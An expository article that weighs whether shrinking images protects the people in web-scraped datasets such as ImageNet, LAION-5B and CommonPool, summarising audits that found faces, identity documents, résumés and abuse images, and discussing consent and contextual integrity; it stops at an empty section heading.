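# Privacy in web-scraped image datasets such as ImageNet, and low resolution as a safeguard

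## Web-scraped image datasets and the case for shrinking the images

A web-scraped dataset is a collection of images that software has copied from websites, usually without anyone asking the people who appear in them or uploaded them. Computer vision, the field that gets computers to interpret and produce images, has relied on such datasets since about 2009, when a group at Princeton University announced ImageNet. The largest public ones now list billions of images. Many of these show people, and some show people's résumés or identity documents.

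Researchers usually shrink these pictures before training models on them, mostly to save computing time, and some shrink them to squares just 64 or 32 pixels a side. A face at that size may be little more than a smudge, which suggests that shrinking might also protect the people shown. Whether it does depends on several claims that are easy to confuse with one another.

### How the Princeton group built ImageNet

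Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out in *ImageNet* to collect pictures for most English nouns. They took their categories from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms into sets called synsets and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy. For example, a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. WordNet has around 80,000 noun synsets, and the group wanted 500 to 1,000 images for each.

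Software first sent the synonyms in each synset to several image search engines. A search engine returns a few hundred to a thousand results at most, so the group ran more queries for each synset. For "whippet", which WordNet defines as a small dog of greyhound type, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

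The group then used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to sort the candidate images. Workers saw batches of candidates with the definition of the synset and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, with more votes for categories that were harder to judge, such as "Burmese cat" compared with "cat". Independent checkers reviewed 80 synsets and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled.

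Deng and colleagues wanted variety, so they encouraged the workers to accept pictures with clutter, several objects or a half-hidden object. The workers only had to confirm that the named object was present. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes this narrow task as a source of labelling errors. It also matters for privacy, because a photograph of a child holding a puppy passes as a photograph of a puppy, and nothing in the task prompted a worker to object to the child.

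By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, but most research uses a much smaller subset, usually called ImageNet-1k. The subset comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly object recognition contest that the project began in 2010. The organisers picked 1,000 categories for it, none of which contains another. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in use since 2012: 1,281,167 training images taken directly from ImageNet, plus 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images that the organisers gathered separately by the same method, from the photo-sharing site Flickr and other search engines. Researchers who say they trained a model "on ImageNet" typically mean this 2012 benchmark, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains.

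Only three of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. People also appear in images of other things, such as dogs and market stalls, and nobody pictured gave consent. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) cite a count that found at least one face in 17% of the images.

ImageNet does not own the copyright in its images, as its website acknowledges. It grants access to the full set for non-commercial research and education, on terms that make each researcher responsible for any claim arising from their use of it. Old releases remain in circulation outside the project's control. Luccioni and Crawford found that 24 of the 65 models they examined in a public library of pretrained networks had used the 2011 release of the full set, which the official site no longer offers.

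### Datasets that consist of web addresses

Scraping the web and then paying crowd workers to check the results became the standard way to build a dataset, according to Luccioni in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. For datasets with billions of images, software replaces the crowd workers. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2008. Their software selected images that came with alt-text, the short description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. It downloaded the images and used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to score how well each image matched its text. Discarding the weak matches removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion.

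The team released a table without the images themselves. Each row gives an image's web address, alt-text, height, width and CLIP score, plus two scores that estimate whether the image has a watermark or is unsuitable for viewing at work. DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 successor with 12.8 billion rows, has the same form but adds a hash (a short code computed from the image) and the position of every face that a detector found.

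To obtain the pictures, a user runs a script that visits each address and copies what is there. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) points out that every user of CommonPool therefore has to scrape the web. The script blurs the detected faces unless the user turns that off. If someone takes a photograph down from its website, later users will not get it, but earlier users keep their copies. The arrangement also makes it less clear who is responsible for removing an image. Hong and colleagues recount that when a person found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that this was up to the website hosting them.

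A CommonPool or LAION user who wants to train on small images therefore starts with the large ones, their captions and their URLs, and shrinks the images afterwards.

### What shrinking does to a picture

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. In a colour picture, each pixel consists of three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Downsampling replaces the picture with one that has fewer pixels, each computed from a patch of the old ones. The simplest good method, box downsampling, averages the pixels in each patch.

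Suppose a two-by-two block of pixels in a black-and-white picture has the brightness values 200, 190, 180 and 190. Shrinking the picture by averaging replaces the block with a single pixel of 190. Four pixels of exactly 190 would give the same result, and so would a bright column of 255s next to a darker column of 125s. Someone who has only the 190 cannot tell from it whether the block was smooth or striped, and the stripe might have been the edge of an eyelid or part of a printed letter.

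For a colour picture, the computer does this three times, once per colour. It can also shrink the picture in stages. *The Limits of Closed-Form Couplings for Few-Step Generation* (2026), a study of image generators, reduced ImageNet pictures to 64×64, then averaged 2×2 blocks of pixels to get 32×32 versions and 4×4 blocks to get 16×16 versions. The next table starts from 224×224, the size researchers usually give ImageNet pictures before training.

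| Size of colour picture | Numbers it holds | Share of the 224×224 total | Pixels of the 224×224 picture behind each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 100% | 1 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 8.2% | 12.25 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 2.0% | 49 |
| 16×16 | 768 | 0.5% | 196 |

Deng and colleagues put the average ImageNet image at around 400×350 pixels, so even the usual 224×224 involves some downsampling, and there is no sharp line at which a picture becomes "low resolution". The width of a face after downsampling depends on how much of the frame it fills. A face 80 pixels wide in a photograph 400 pixels wide comes out about 13 pixels wide at 64×64, 6 at 32×32 and 3 at 16×16. A face that fills the whole frame comes out nearly 64 pixels wide at 64×64 and nearly 32 at 32×32.

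### Downsampled ImageNet

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank the images in ImageNet-1k to 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 pixels and released the results for download. They kept every image and category, so everyone who appears in ImageNet-1k is also in the small versions.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues shrank the images to save computing time and disk space, and gave no privacy reason for doing so. In 2017, training a strong ImageNet model took several months of processor time, which is a lot for someone testing dozens of designs. The full-size images took up 145 gigabytes, and the three smaller versions took up 16, 4 and 1. The researchers hoped that choices that worked well on small images would also work on large ones. They found some support for this, since the best learning rates (the size of the steps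 in which a network adjusts itself) were much the same at all three sizes. They also compared six ways of shrinking the images. Five performed about equally, and they chose one of these, box averaging. The sixth, which keeps one pixel from each patch and discards the others, did worse. At 32×32, their largest network made about as many errors as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, had made on full-size images.

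The small versions are now common in research. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers the Chrabaszcz images ready-made as *imagenet_resized*, so a student can train on 64×64 ImageNet without ever storing a full-size photograph. Researchers who study image generators often use these sizes because training a generator takes a lot of computing power. The models in *Flow Matching with Semidiscrete Couplings* (2025) needed eight high-end Nvidia processors at 32×32 and sixteen at 64×64. *The Limits of Closed-Form Couplings* uses the same pictures at several sizes to vary how many numbers describe an image while keeping the subject fixed.

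Tiny ImageNet is a separate, smaller dataset with 100,000 training images from 200 of ImageNet's categories, at 64×64 pixels. It was made in 2015 for a Stanford course, and researchers still use it. For example, *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) uses it to test how well an attacker can reconstruct images.

### Has anyone offered low resolution as a safeguard?

Machine-learning conferences now commonly ask researchers whether their data contain personal information and whether the people concerned agreed. For ImageNet, it is hard to find an answer that cites the small size of the images. *A Multi-Resolution Framework for U-Nets with Applications to Hierarchical VAEs* (2023) uses ImageNet at 32×32 but does not make this argument. It reports finding no process that had kept personal or offensive content out of the dataset, and calls the presence of such content "somewhat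 likely".

The dataset notes in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) concede that ImageNet contains people who did not consent and that the images can count as personally identifiable information. The datasheet for CommonPool, part of *DataComp* (2023), calls it "highly likely" that the collection includes sensitive data. It adds that identification may still be possible after faces are blurred, since captions contain names and a well-known athlete may be recognisable from clothing. *Multisample Flow Matching* (2023) trained generators on 32×32 and 64×64 images, but it made these by shrinking the official face-blurred ImageNet, which grew out of *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021).

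The low-resolution argument about web-scraped photographs is therefore a reconstruction of what someone who trains on 32×32 images could reasonably say in their own defence. It would be unfair to attribute it to any of the researchers above.

The central claims in the case for shrinking images appear in published research on cameras. Engineers want cameras that can detect a fall or count the people in a room without recording who they are. *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* (2016) proposes video of 16×12 pixels, in which a face covers at most 5×7 pixels. The researchers reason that the best low-resolution face recognition of the time was only 50 to 60% accurate on faces of 16×16 pixels, so neither people nor machines should be able to recognize a face at 5×7. They also tried to sharpen the video with a neural network but saw no facial detail recovered.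 A follow-up, *Extreme Low Resolution Activity Recognition with Multi-Siamese Embedding Learning* (2017), asserts without qualification that faces in such video "are not identifiable".

*How low can you go?* (2020) comes closer to the case of a training set, because it trained a person detector on shrunken camera images. It describes extremely low-resolution sensors as preserving privacy automatically. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) still lists extremely low-resolution imaging among the ways to hide someone's identity. For *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (2025), researchers collected 130 indoor images that showed a face, a debit card, a passport or a private chat. They had a model judge at various resolutions whether each image contained private information and whether that information was readable. They also cite a user study that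 favoured 16×16 pixels.

Applying this reasoning to ImageNet takes some care. A 16×12 frame has 192 pixels, while a 32×32 image has 1,024 and a 64×64 image has 4,096. A camera with a coarse sensor also never records a sharp image, whereas every image in downsampled ImageNet began as a full-size photograph on a web page. An argument about ImageNet therefore has to cover those originals too.

### The low-resolution argument

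Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The privacy harm lies in someone identifying the people shown, or reading private details about them, from the images used in training.
2. At low resolution, nobody can do either.
3. Nobody can recover the detail that downsampling has removed.
4. Nothing else in the small image, or in the record that comes with it, leads back to the person.
5. A model trained only on small images can reveal nothing beyond what is in them.

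So training on downsampled images carries little privacy risk.

Premise 1 is a claim about ethics and law, so it does not depend on image resolution. Identifying someone here means singling them out, from the data alone or by combining it with other available information. Anyone who thinks the wrong was done when the photograph was copied without permission will reject this premise, whatever the resolution.

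The second and third premises concern what is in the picture. The second covers any person or machine that inspects the small image as it is, and the third covers those that first try to restore it. The third is appealing because shrinking the image replaces each patch of pixels with its average. A great many patches average to 190, and the small image does not record which of them was in the original.

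Premise 4 is needed because images usually come with other information. At first sight, the premise looks more plausible for some datasets than for others. The files that Chrabaszcz and colleagues distribute contain the small images, their category labels and one average image for the whole set, with no names or web addresses. A row of LAION-5B contains the web address of the original image and any text about it taken from the web page. The premise must also hold if someone ignores the accompanying information and searches the web for the original photograph.

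Premise 5 shifts the argument from the data to the model. Neural networks sometimes retain particular training images closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. A defender of low resolution can accept this and argue that no one can extract more than a 32×32 picture from a network trained only on 32×32 pictures, which the earlier premises have already dealt with.

The conclusion is about training, but it also covers a student who downloads the ready-made 64×64 files. Someone who downloads millions of full-size photographs from a list of web addresses and then shrinks them has also collected and handled the originals, and the argument does not justify that step.

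## What audits have found in ImageNet and larger datasets

Several groups have audited web-scraped datasets, systematically examining what the photographs show to find out how much there is to protect. Even ImageNet-1k is too big for a small team to look through picture by picture. Auditors therefore use software to pick out images and check some of them by hand, or they study a random sample and scale up the result. A figure from an audit can be a count made by people, a count made by software, or an estimate for billions of pictures that nobody has looked at, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

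### People in ImageNet-1k

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) carried out what they called a census of ImageNet-1k, using ready-made models to detect faces and estimate each person's age and gender. One set of models, InsightFace, detected 101,070 people in 83,436 of the training and validation images. Another model, DEX, detected 132,201 people in the training images alone, though Prabhu and Birhane considered it more likely to mistake other things for faces. They summarise these counts as 8 to 10% of the dataset, but that is the number of people per hundred images. The share of images with a detected face is lower, at about 6%, because some images show several people.

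ImageNet's own team soon arrived at a much higher figure, the 17% that Luccioni and Crawford cite. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, they ran Amazon's commercial face detector, Rekognition, on all of ImageNet-1k, including the test images. Mechanical Turk workers then corrected the boxes the software had drawn around faces and added boxes for any faces it had missed.

| | Prabhu and Birhane, using InsightFace | *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* |
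|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1,331,167 | 1,431,093 |
| Images with at least one face | 83,436 (6.3%) | 243,198 (17.0%) |
| Faces | 101,070 | 562,626 |
| Faces per image that has any | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Human correction of one count but not the other probably explains only a small part of the gap. The ImageNet team had two graduate students check 50 images from each of 20 categories in which they expected the detector to do badly. In the ten categories with the most faces, such as volleyball and basketball, Rekognition had missed 43 faces in 500 images, and the crowd workers reduced this to 19. In ten categories of mammals, it had wrongly marked 104 things as human faces, many of them the faces of gorillas and dogs, and the workers reduced this to 20. The workers therefore removed more boxes than they added in these difficult categories, so Rekognition must have detected far more faces than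 InsightFace before any human correction. Many of the extra faces probably belong to crowds and people in the background, since the number of faces per image is also higher.

The 17% is therefore the better figure, although it counts faces rather than people, so it leaves out anyone turned away from the camera. Rekognition also detects at most 100 faces per picture, so it can miss some in photographs of sports crowds.

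The share of images that contain a face also varies widely between categories. It is 97.5% for bridegrooms and 0.1% for the rock beauty, a tropical fish, and it exceeds half in 106 of the 1,000 categories. Among broader groups, faces appear in 59% of clothing images, 48% of musical instrument images and 35% of wheeled vehicle images. The figure is less than 2% for birds and insects, so a researcher who trains only on those groups largely avoids the problem at any resolution.

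### Intimate pictures and children in ImageNet-1k

Prabhu and Birhane also looked for intimate photographs. They used a classifier to score how pornographic or sexual each image looked, then averaged the scores within each category. Five categories of clothing stood out: bikinis, brassieres, miniskirts and two overlapping categories of one-piece swimsuits. Five volunteers checked the roughly 7,000 images in these categories by hand. They kept an image only if all five assigned it to the same type: voyeuristic beach photographs, pictures taken up someone's skirt, pictures of exposed private parts, or pornography. This left 61 images, or 62 according to the paper's summary. The largest group was 24 beach photographs in the bikini category.

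These counts are firm, but they cover only five clothing categories. The volunteers did not check the other 995, and at least one picture with exposed genitals was found in the kimono category. It was an art photograph, which shows how little a checker can learn from a picture's content about whether the person in it agreed. The counts also leave out doubtful cases, because all five volunteers had to agree, so the true number for the five categories is probably higher. Prabhu and Birhane identified some of the women by name with a commercial reverse image search, and withheld the details.

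Prabhu and Birhane found babies and children in at least 30 categories, including not only cribs, cradles and bibs but also computer keyboards, screwdrivers and plastic bags. They do not say how many children there are, and their software could not have counted them reliably. InsightFace and DEX agreed closely on the number of people in each category, with a correlation of 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation for average ages was only 0.57.

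Since then, the ImageNet team has changed the full dataset more than ImageNet-1k, the subset that most researchers use. ImageNet (2021) explains that the team removed 2,702 categories of people from the full dataset because those categories might lead models to behave badly. The team did not change the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-1k, but it released the face positions used to make the blurred version so that others could blur the faces too.

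The original ImageNet-1k is still easy to get. In June 2026, ImageNet's download page directed people who wanted it to Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and data-science competitions. The page did not mention blurring and listed 1,281,167 training images, the same number as in 2012. Deleting the intimate pictures would have lowered that number, so they are presumably still in the dataset.

80 Million Tiny Images was a collection of 32×32 pictures from the web. Its creators had estimated that 23% of the pictures showed people. The dataset had been in use for over a decade when Prabhu and Birhane found racist slurs among its category names. After the press reported this, the creators withdrew the whole dataset.

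### Identity documents and other personal records in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool in 2025, using a random sample of 12.8 million rows, or one in every thousand. They downloaded the images that April with the standard script and settings. About 21% of the links failed, leaving about 10 million images.

Hong and colleagues first used software to read any text in the images. They then ran this text and the captions through Presidio, a Microsoft program that flags possible names, addresses, card numbers and other personal details. Presidio makes many mistakes, and often takes a random string of digits for an account number. The researchers therefore used it only to find candidates, along with searches for keywords such as "driver's license", and checked the images by eye before counting anything as a personal record.

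In CommonPool, the researchers found credit cards showing the holder's full name and security code, American driving licences and social security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates, mostly those of celebrities. They give no totals for any of these, so the number of such documents is unknown. They traced one military document, which showed a social security number, to a social media account in the same name. CommonPool had picked up a copy from a separate image-hosting site, where it would have stayed online even if the owner had deleted the original post.

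The researchers counted résumés by searching the images' text for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". The search returned 3,770 rows, of which 3,634 still led to an image. They discarded images that were illegible, obviously fake or not résumés, which left 805. They then looked for each person online, and accepted a match only if a LinkedIn profile or news article shared at least three details with the résumé, such as job title, city and year of graduation. They found matches for 168 of the 805.

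Most of these 168 résumés give contact details, and 112 include a postal address. Some mention a disability, a religion or a criminal record, and some have passport or driving licence numbers. Some also include other people's details, such as referees' contact details and children's birth dates. Of the images, 107 came from Bing and Pinterest servers. Both sites hold many copies of pictures from elsewhere, so the people described may never have put their résumés there.

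A page of small print, such as a résumé, is unreadable at 64×64 because each line of text gets roughly one row of pixels. Shrinking the image doesn't change the caption, however. Hong and colleagues found 142 rows in which the caption or the text in the image gave someone's full name along with their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Many of these people were celebrities or had talked to a journalist about the subject. All but three of the images showed a face, and in 20 of those the face-blurring script would not have blurred it.

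Researchers searched for children's records by keyword and found birth certificates, passport details and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. These pictures often came from news articles or blogs, and the parents may well have agreed to their publication there.

Hong and colleagues also looked at all 315 sampled images from websites that had joined certification programmes under COPPA, the American law on children's privacy online. Only 14 showed a child's face, and 14 contained a name. They also checked a longer list of sites that a web-security company had rated safe for children, and found mostly toys and cartoons. Neither search is much help in estimating the number of children in CommonPool, since most photographs of children are presumably on other websites.

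Another source of personal information is the Exif record, data that cameras and editing programs store inside an image file. It can include the owner's name and when and where the picture was taken. The script that downloads CommonPool copies this record into the dataset separately from the picture, so shrinking the images later does not remove it. In the sample, 102,000 images had an entry for location. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which would mean about 29,000 images in the sample. About 6% of the images with coordinates also had a full name in the record.

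### From a sample to billions of images

Hong and colleagues scaled three of their counts up to the whole of CommonPool.

| What they counted | Count | Size of sample | Estimate for all 12.8 billion rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés matched to someone online | 168 | 12.8 million rows | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images from websites in the COPPA programmes | 315 | 12.8 million rows | 272,000 to 358,000 |
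| Images with a human face that the script would leave unblurred | 854 | 100,000 images | 100 to 119 million |

The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so finding 168 résumés in it gives an estimate of 168,000 in the whole. The count would differ somewhat in another random sample. For rare items, this variation is typically about the square root of the count, which here is 13. The researchers used a 95% confidence range, widened somewhat because they were estimating several quantities at once. It extends about two and a half times 13 in either direction, from 136 to 200 résumés in a sample of this size. Multiplying by a thousand gives the published range of 136,000 to 200,000 for the whole dataset.

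The range accounts only for sampling error. It does not account for résumés the search missed, such as those in another language, or for people with no public profile to match, so the true number of genuine résumés is likely to be higher. The estimate for the COPPA websites covers every image from those sites, not just images of children. Fewer than one in twenty of the 315 images showed a child's face.

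The estimate of unblurred faces is by far the largest. The download script blurs only the faces that a free detector called SCRFD marked with a box. In a test by CommonPool's creators, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.75% for Rekognition. To see what SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. Rekognition detected at least one face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had detected none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in the other 234.

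In the sample, 0.854% of images had a human face but no bounding box. At that rate, the full dataset of 12.8 billion rows would contain about 109 million such images. The standard error of a count of 854 is roughly its square root, 29. A range of 2.5 standard errors on either side gives 781 to 927 images per 100,000, or 100 to 119 million in the whole dataset.

This figure underestimates the number of unblurred faces because it counts images, some of which will show more than one face. It also leaves out any face that both detectors missed, and about 1,500 images in which SCRFD detected some faces but Rekognition detected more. However, it covers all the rows in the dataset, and about a fifth of the links were dead by April 2025, so someone downloading CommonPool then would have received fewer unblurred faces than someone who did so in 2023.

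Most of the missed faces were small, with boxes of less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. In a photograph 400 pixels wide, such a face would be about three pixels wide after shrinking to 64×64. Shrinking is therefore most likely to hide the faces that blurring tends to miss. However, Hong and colleagues also found many sharp, high-quality faces among those missed. Of the 854 images, 155 came with a location and 52 with a name, in the caption or the picture, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. They did not scale these figures up to the full dataset.

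### Medical photographs and abuse images in LAION-5B

Much of what is known about private material in LAION-5B comes from investigations that each looked for one kind of image. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data* (2022) describes an early case, in which an artist who goes by the name Lapine found photographs that a doctor had taken in 2013. According to the AI Incident Database's *Lapine*, Ars Technica confirmed that the dataset referred to the pictures and found thousands of similar photographs of patients. Because this was a journalist's search and not a systematic count, it does not show how many such photographs there are in total or how many patients had agreed to publication.

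The most serious finding came in December 2023, when *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported on a search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology. Downloading suspected images to inspect them would have been illegal, so the investigation had to proceed without anyone at Stanford seeing them.

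Thiel's team started with the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe. They sent the web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and computes a perceptual hash, a short code based on the image's coarse appearance that stays nearly the same when the image is resized. PhotoDNA compares this code with those of known abuse images. The team passed the address of each match to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff could legally look at the image. The team then used the confirmed cases to search LAION-5B for similar images, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. To find abuse images not yet on any list, they used a classifier made by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and the Canadian centre checked the images rated most likely to be abuse.

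404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The team had examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Those entries were about half a percent of LAION-5B, but they were the ones most likely to contain such material, so multiplying the result by 200 would not give a valid estimate for the whole dataset. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and guessed that the true number was two to five times what they had found.

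### The cleaned version of LAION-5B

LAION, the German non-profit organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it at once. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). LAION had obtained more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and another list from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of the LAION-5B images that it had computed in 2023, and found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported.

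If LAION had removed only those rows, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have compared it with the new one to get a list of links to abuse images. To make the illegal links hard to pick out, LAION also removed other rows with high scores for unsafe content, 65 million from one version of the new dataset and 176 million from a stricter one.

LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only on working links to exact copies of listed images, since many of the links were probably dead. LAION used exact hashes, which change completely if anything in the file changes, a weakness Thiel had pointed out when using the same hashes. They would have missed a resized copy of a known image, as well as any image that no child-protection organisation had seen yet. The number of other abuse images remains unknown, so LAION goes too far in saying that its figure refutes claims of many thousands. Thiel's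 estimate of two to five times more is no better established, as it was admittedly a gut feeling.

The new version also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images on their disks unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. The same is true of anyone who shrank the pictures afterwards.

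### Photographs of children in LAION-5B

Publishing a child's photograph with a name and address can be harmful even if the photograph is innocent, as most of those in LAION-5B presumably are. Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, including pictures of births, birthday parties and school presentations. Some of the children's names were in the captions or URLs. One picture of a two-year-old with a newborn sister came with both children's names and the exact location of the hospital. Families had posted many of the photographs on personal blogs or video sites where few people saw them, and an ordinary online search did not seem to find them.

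Human Rights Watch then did the same for Australia. By September 2024, it had identified 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to its *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024).

These numbers can't be scaled up to the whole dataset, because the small sample cannot have been a random draw from it. Hye Jung Han, who led the work, described the sample as "a random set of about 5,000 images", as quoted in Xataka On's *AI Models Are Being Trained With Photos of Children*. Han said that 190 of the photographs were of Australian children. If the set had been drawn at random from all 5.85 billion rows, LAION-5B would contain about 220 million pictures of Australian children, or eight for every inhabitant of Australia, which is implausible. The researchers must have looked in places where such pictures were likely to be. Human Rights Watch did not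 publish an estimate for the whole dataset, but reasonably said that it probably contained many more identifiable children.

LAION removed these pictures too. LAION says that Human Rights Watch reported 399 links, and that it deleted every matching row even though it could confirm private information in only some of the links. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photographs it had reported were gone from the new release.

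### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

Audits have since found abuse images in NudeNet, a much smaller dataset of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image-hosting services and pornographic websites. Researchers use it to train software that detects nudity. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that NudeNet contained nearly 680 images that staff knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed victims the authorities had identified or already knew about.

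That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher rate than anyone has found in LAION-5B, as expected in a collection of mostly nude pictures. The true rate is at least this high, because the centre searched only for material it already knew. The website Academic Torrents had distributed the dataset since June 2019 and took the images down after the centre sent it a notice. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, trained on it or used a classifier trained on it.

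## What makes a public photograph a privacy matter for those who train on it

Every picture the auditors found was on a public web page when software copied it, so people who train on such pictures may wonder what is left to protect. If the only harm is that someone could identify the people shown or read private details about them, as in premise 1, making the images small enough prevents it. But people also object to being in these datasets for reasons other than being recognised, and shrinking the images may not address those.

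### A beach photograph and four concerns

Suppose Ana photographs her friend Ben asleep on a beach in swimming trunks. She posts the picture on a photo-sharing site for their friends, with the caption "Ben, burnt again". The site makes albums public by default, and Ana never changes the setting. About thirty people see the picture, all of whom know Ben. Years later, a program copies it into a dataset as one of a thousand examples of a seashore.

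Ben might dislike strangers looking at him half dressed, even if none of them ever learn who he is. Shrinking the picture reduces this exposure, because someone scrolling through a folder of 32×32 images would see only a pinkish shape on a yellow background. But the crowd workers who confirmed that the picture showed a seashore saw it at full size.

A second concern is identifiability. A stranger who works out that the sleeping man is Ben can connect the picture with his job or address and treat him differently because of it. Premise 1 covers this concern and part of the concern about exposure. Whether shrinking the image prevents identification depends on the other premises, and the caption gives Ben's first name at any resolution.

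Consent is a separate matter. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person shown in a picture from its copyright owner, its uploader and the website that hosts it, and point out that the person shown may not know about the upload. Ana owned the picture and uploaded it, but she did not agree to its use in training, and nobody asked Ben about the upload or the training. Shrinking the picture does not make up for the missing consent, and the picture was copied before it was shrunk.

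Shrinking an image can still affect how much the missing permission matters. Few people think a geographer must ask every sunbather before counting the people on a beach from a clifftop, because a count reveals so little about each of them. A defender of small images can argue that training on a 32×32 picture of Ben is closer to counting him than to photographing him. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if the picture reveals about as little as a count would.

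The last concern is that the picture may be used outside the setting in which Ana shared it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), argues that privacy is more about letting information travel in ways that suit the setting it came from than about keeping it secret. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. In later work, Nissenbaum describes such expectations by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is passed on.

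Ana sent the photo of Ben's day at the beach to their friends, with the understanding that they would look, perhaps tease him, and do nothing more with it. The dataset has a different sender and thousands of different recipients, who may keep the picture indefinitely and build products with it. Shrinking the picture changes only the kind of information it conveys, not the new sender, recipients or terms.

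Nissenbaum holds that such a change can be justified if the new use serves people well enough and fits the purposes of the original setting, so it matters what the researcher is making. Ben might not mind his photo helping software to recognise beaches, but he might well mind it helping a company to build software that picks out half-dressed bodies, and a 64×64 picture can be useful for either.

Premise 1 is therefore too narrow an account of privacy. Someone who relies on the low-resolution argument can still defend the weaker claim that training on small images carries little risk of exposure or identification, but would then have to address consent and context separately.

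### The case that public images raise little new concern

The usual answer is that the pictures were already public. Anyone could open Ana's page, and search engines had probably copied the photograph long before any researcher did. In the dataset, it is one of more than a million pictures, and nobody is likely to look at it. Training adjusts a network very slightly in response to each picture, and the network is meant to learn what beaches look like. The benefits are also large. Even Prabhu and Birhane, who are among ImageNet's sharpest critics, acknowledge its pivotal part in the rise of deep learning. Finding a million strangers and asking for their consent is impossible in practice, so ImageNet could not have been built under a strict consent rule.

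This argument is strong, especially about the harm that one more researcher does. It is weakest where it moves from "anyone could see it" to "it makes no difference who does". Thirty people saw Ben's picture, and without the dataset the number might have stayed near thirty. The families whose photographs Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B were in a similar position.

Michael Zimmer examined a similar defence in *"But the data is already public"* (2010). Researchers had collected the Facebook profiles of a whole year of students at an American college and released them without names, but outsiders soon worked out that the college was Harvard. The researchers had used assistants from the college to gather the profiles, and some of these were not public because the students had made them visible only to people at the college.

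Copying also prevents people from withdrawing a photograph they no longer want public. If Ben asks Ana to delete the picture, she can do so in a minute, but the copies in the dataset remain.

A dataset can also make people easier to find. The makers of LAION-5B pointed to a tool that let anyone search its images by text, so that people could find their own pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues note that the same tool would help someone gathering information about another person. They make a similar point about CommonPool's face positions, which are included for blurring but can also be used to extract the faces.

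Each researcher's copy may do negligible harm even if all the copies together do significant harm. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote, and they could have defended each download as making no difference. The benefit to science justifies using a picture of Ben only to the extent that the research needs one, and a study of beaches might do as well without him.

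The defence that the photographs are already public is, on balance, good enough for a student who trains an object recogniser on an existing copy of ImageNet-1k and publishes only its accuracy. Using small images strengthens it, because anyone who sees the student's files could learn less from them. The defence is much weaker for a group that scrapes new pictures of people or puts a dataset online, because that group makes new copies and gives more people access to them.

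### Why a Creative Commons licence does not settle consent

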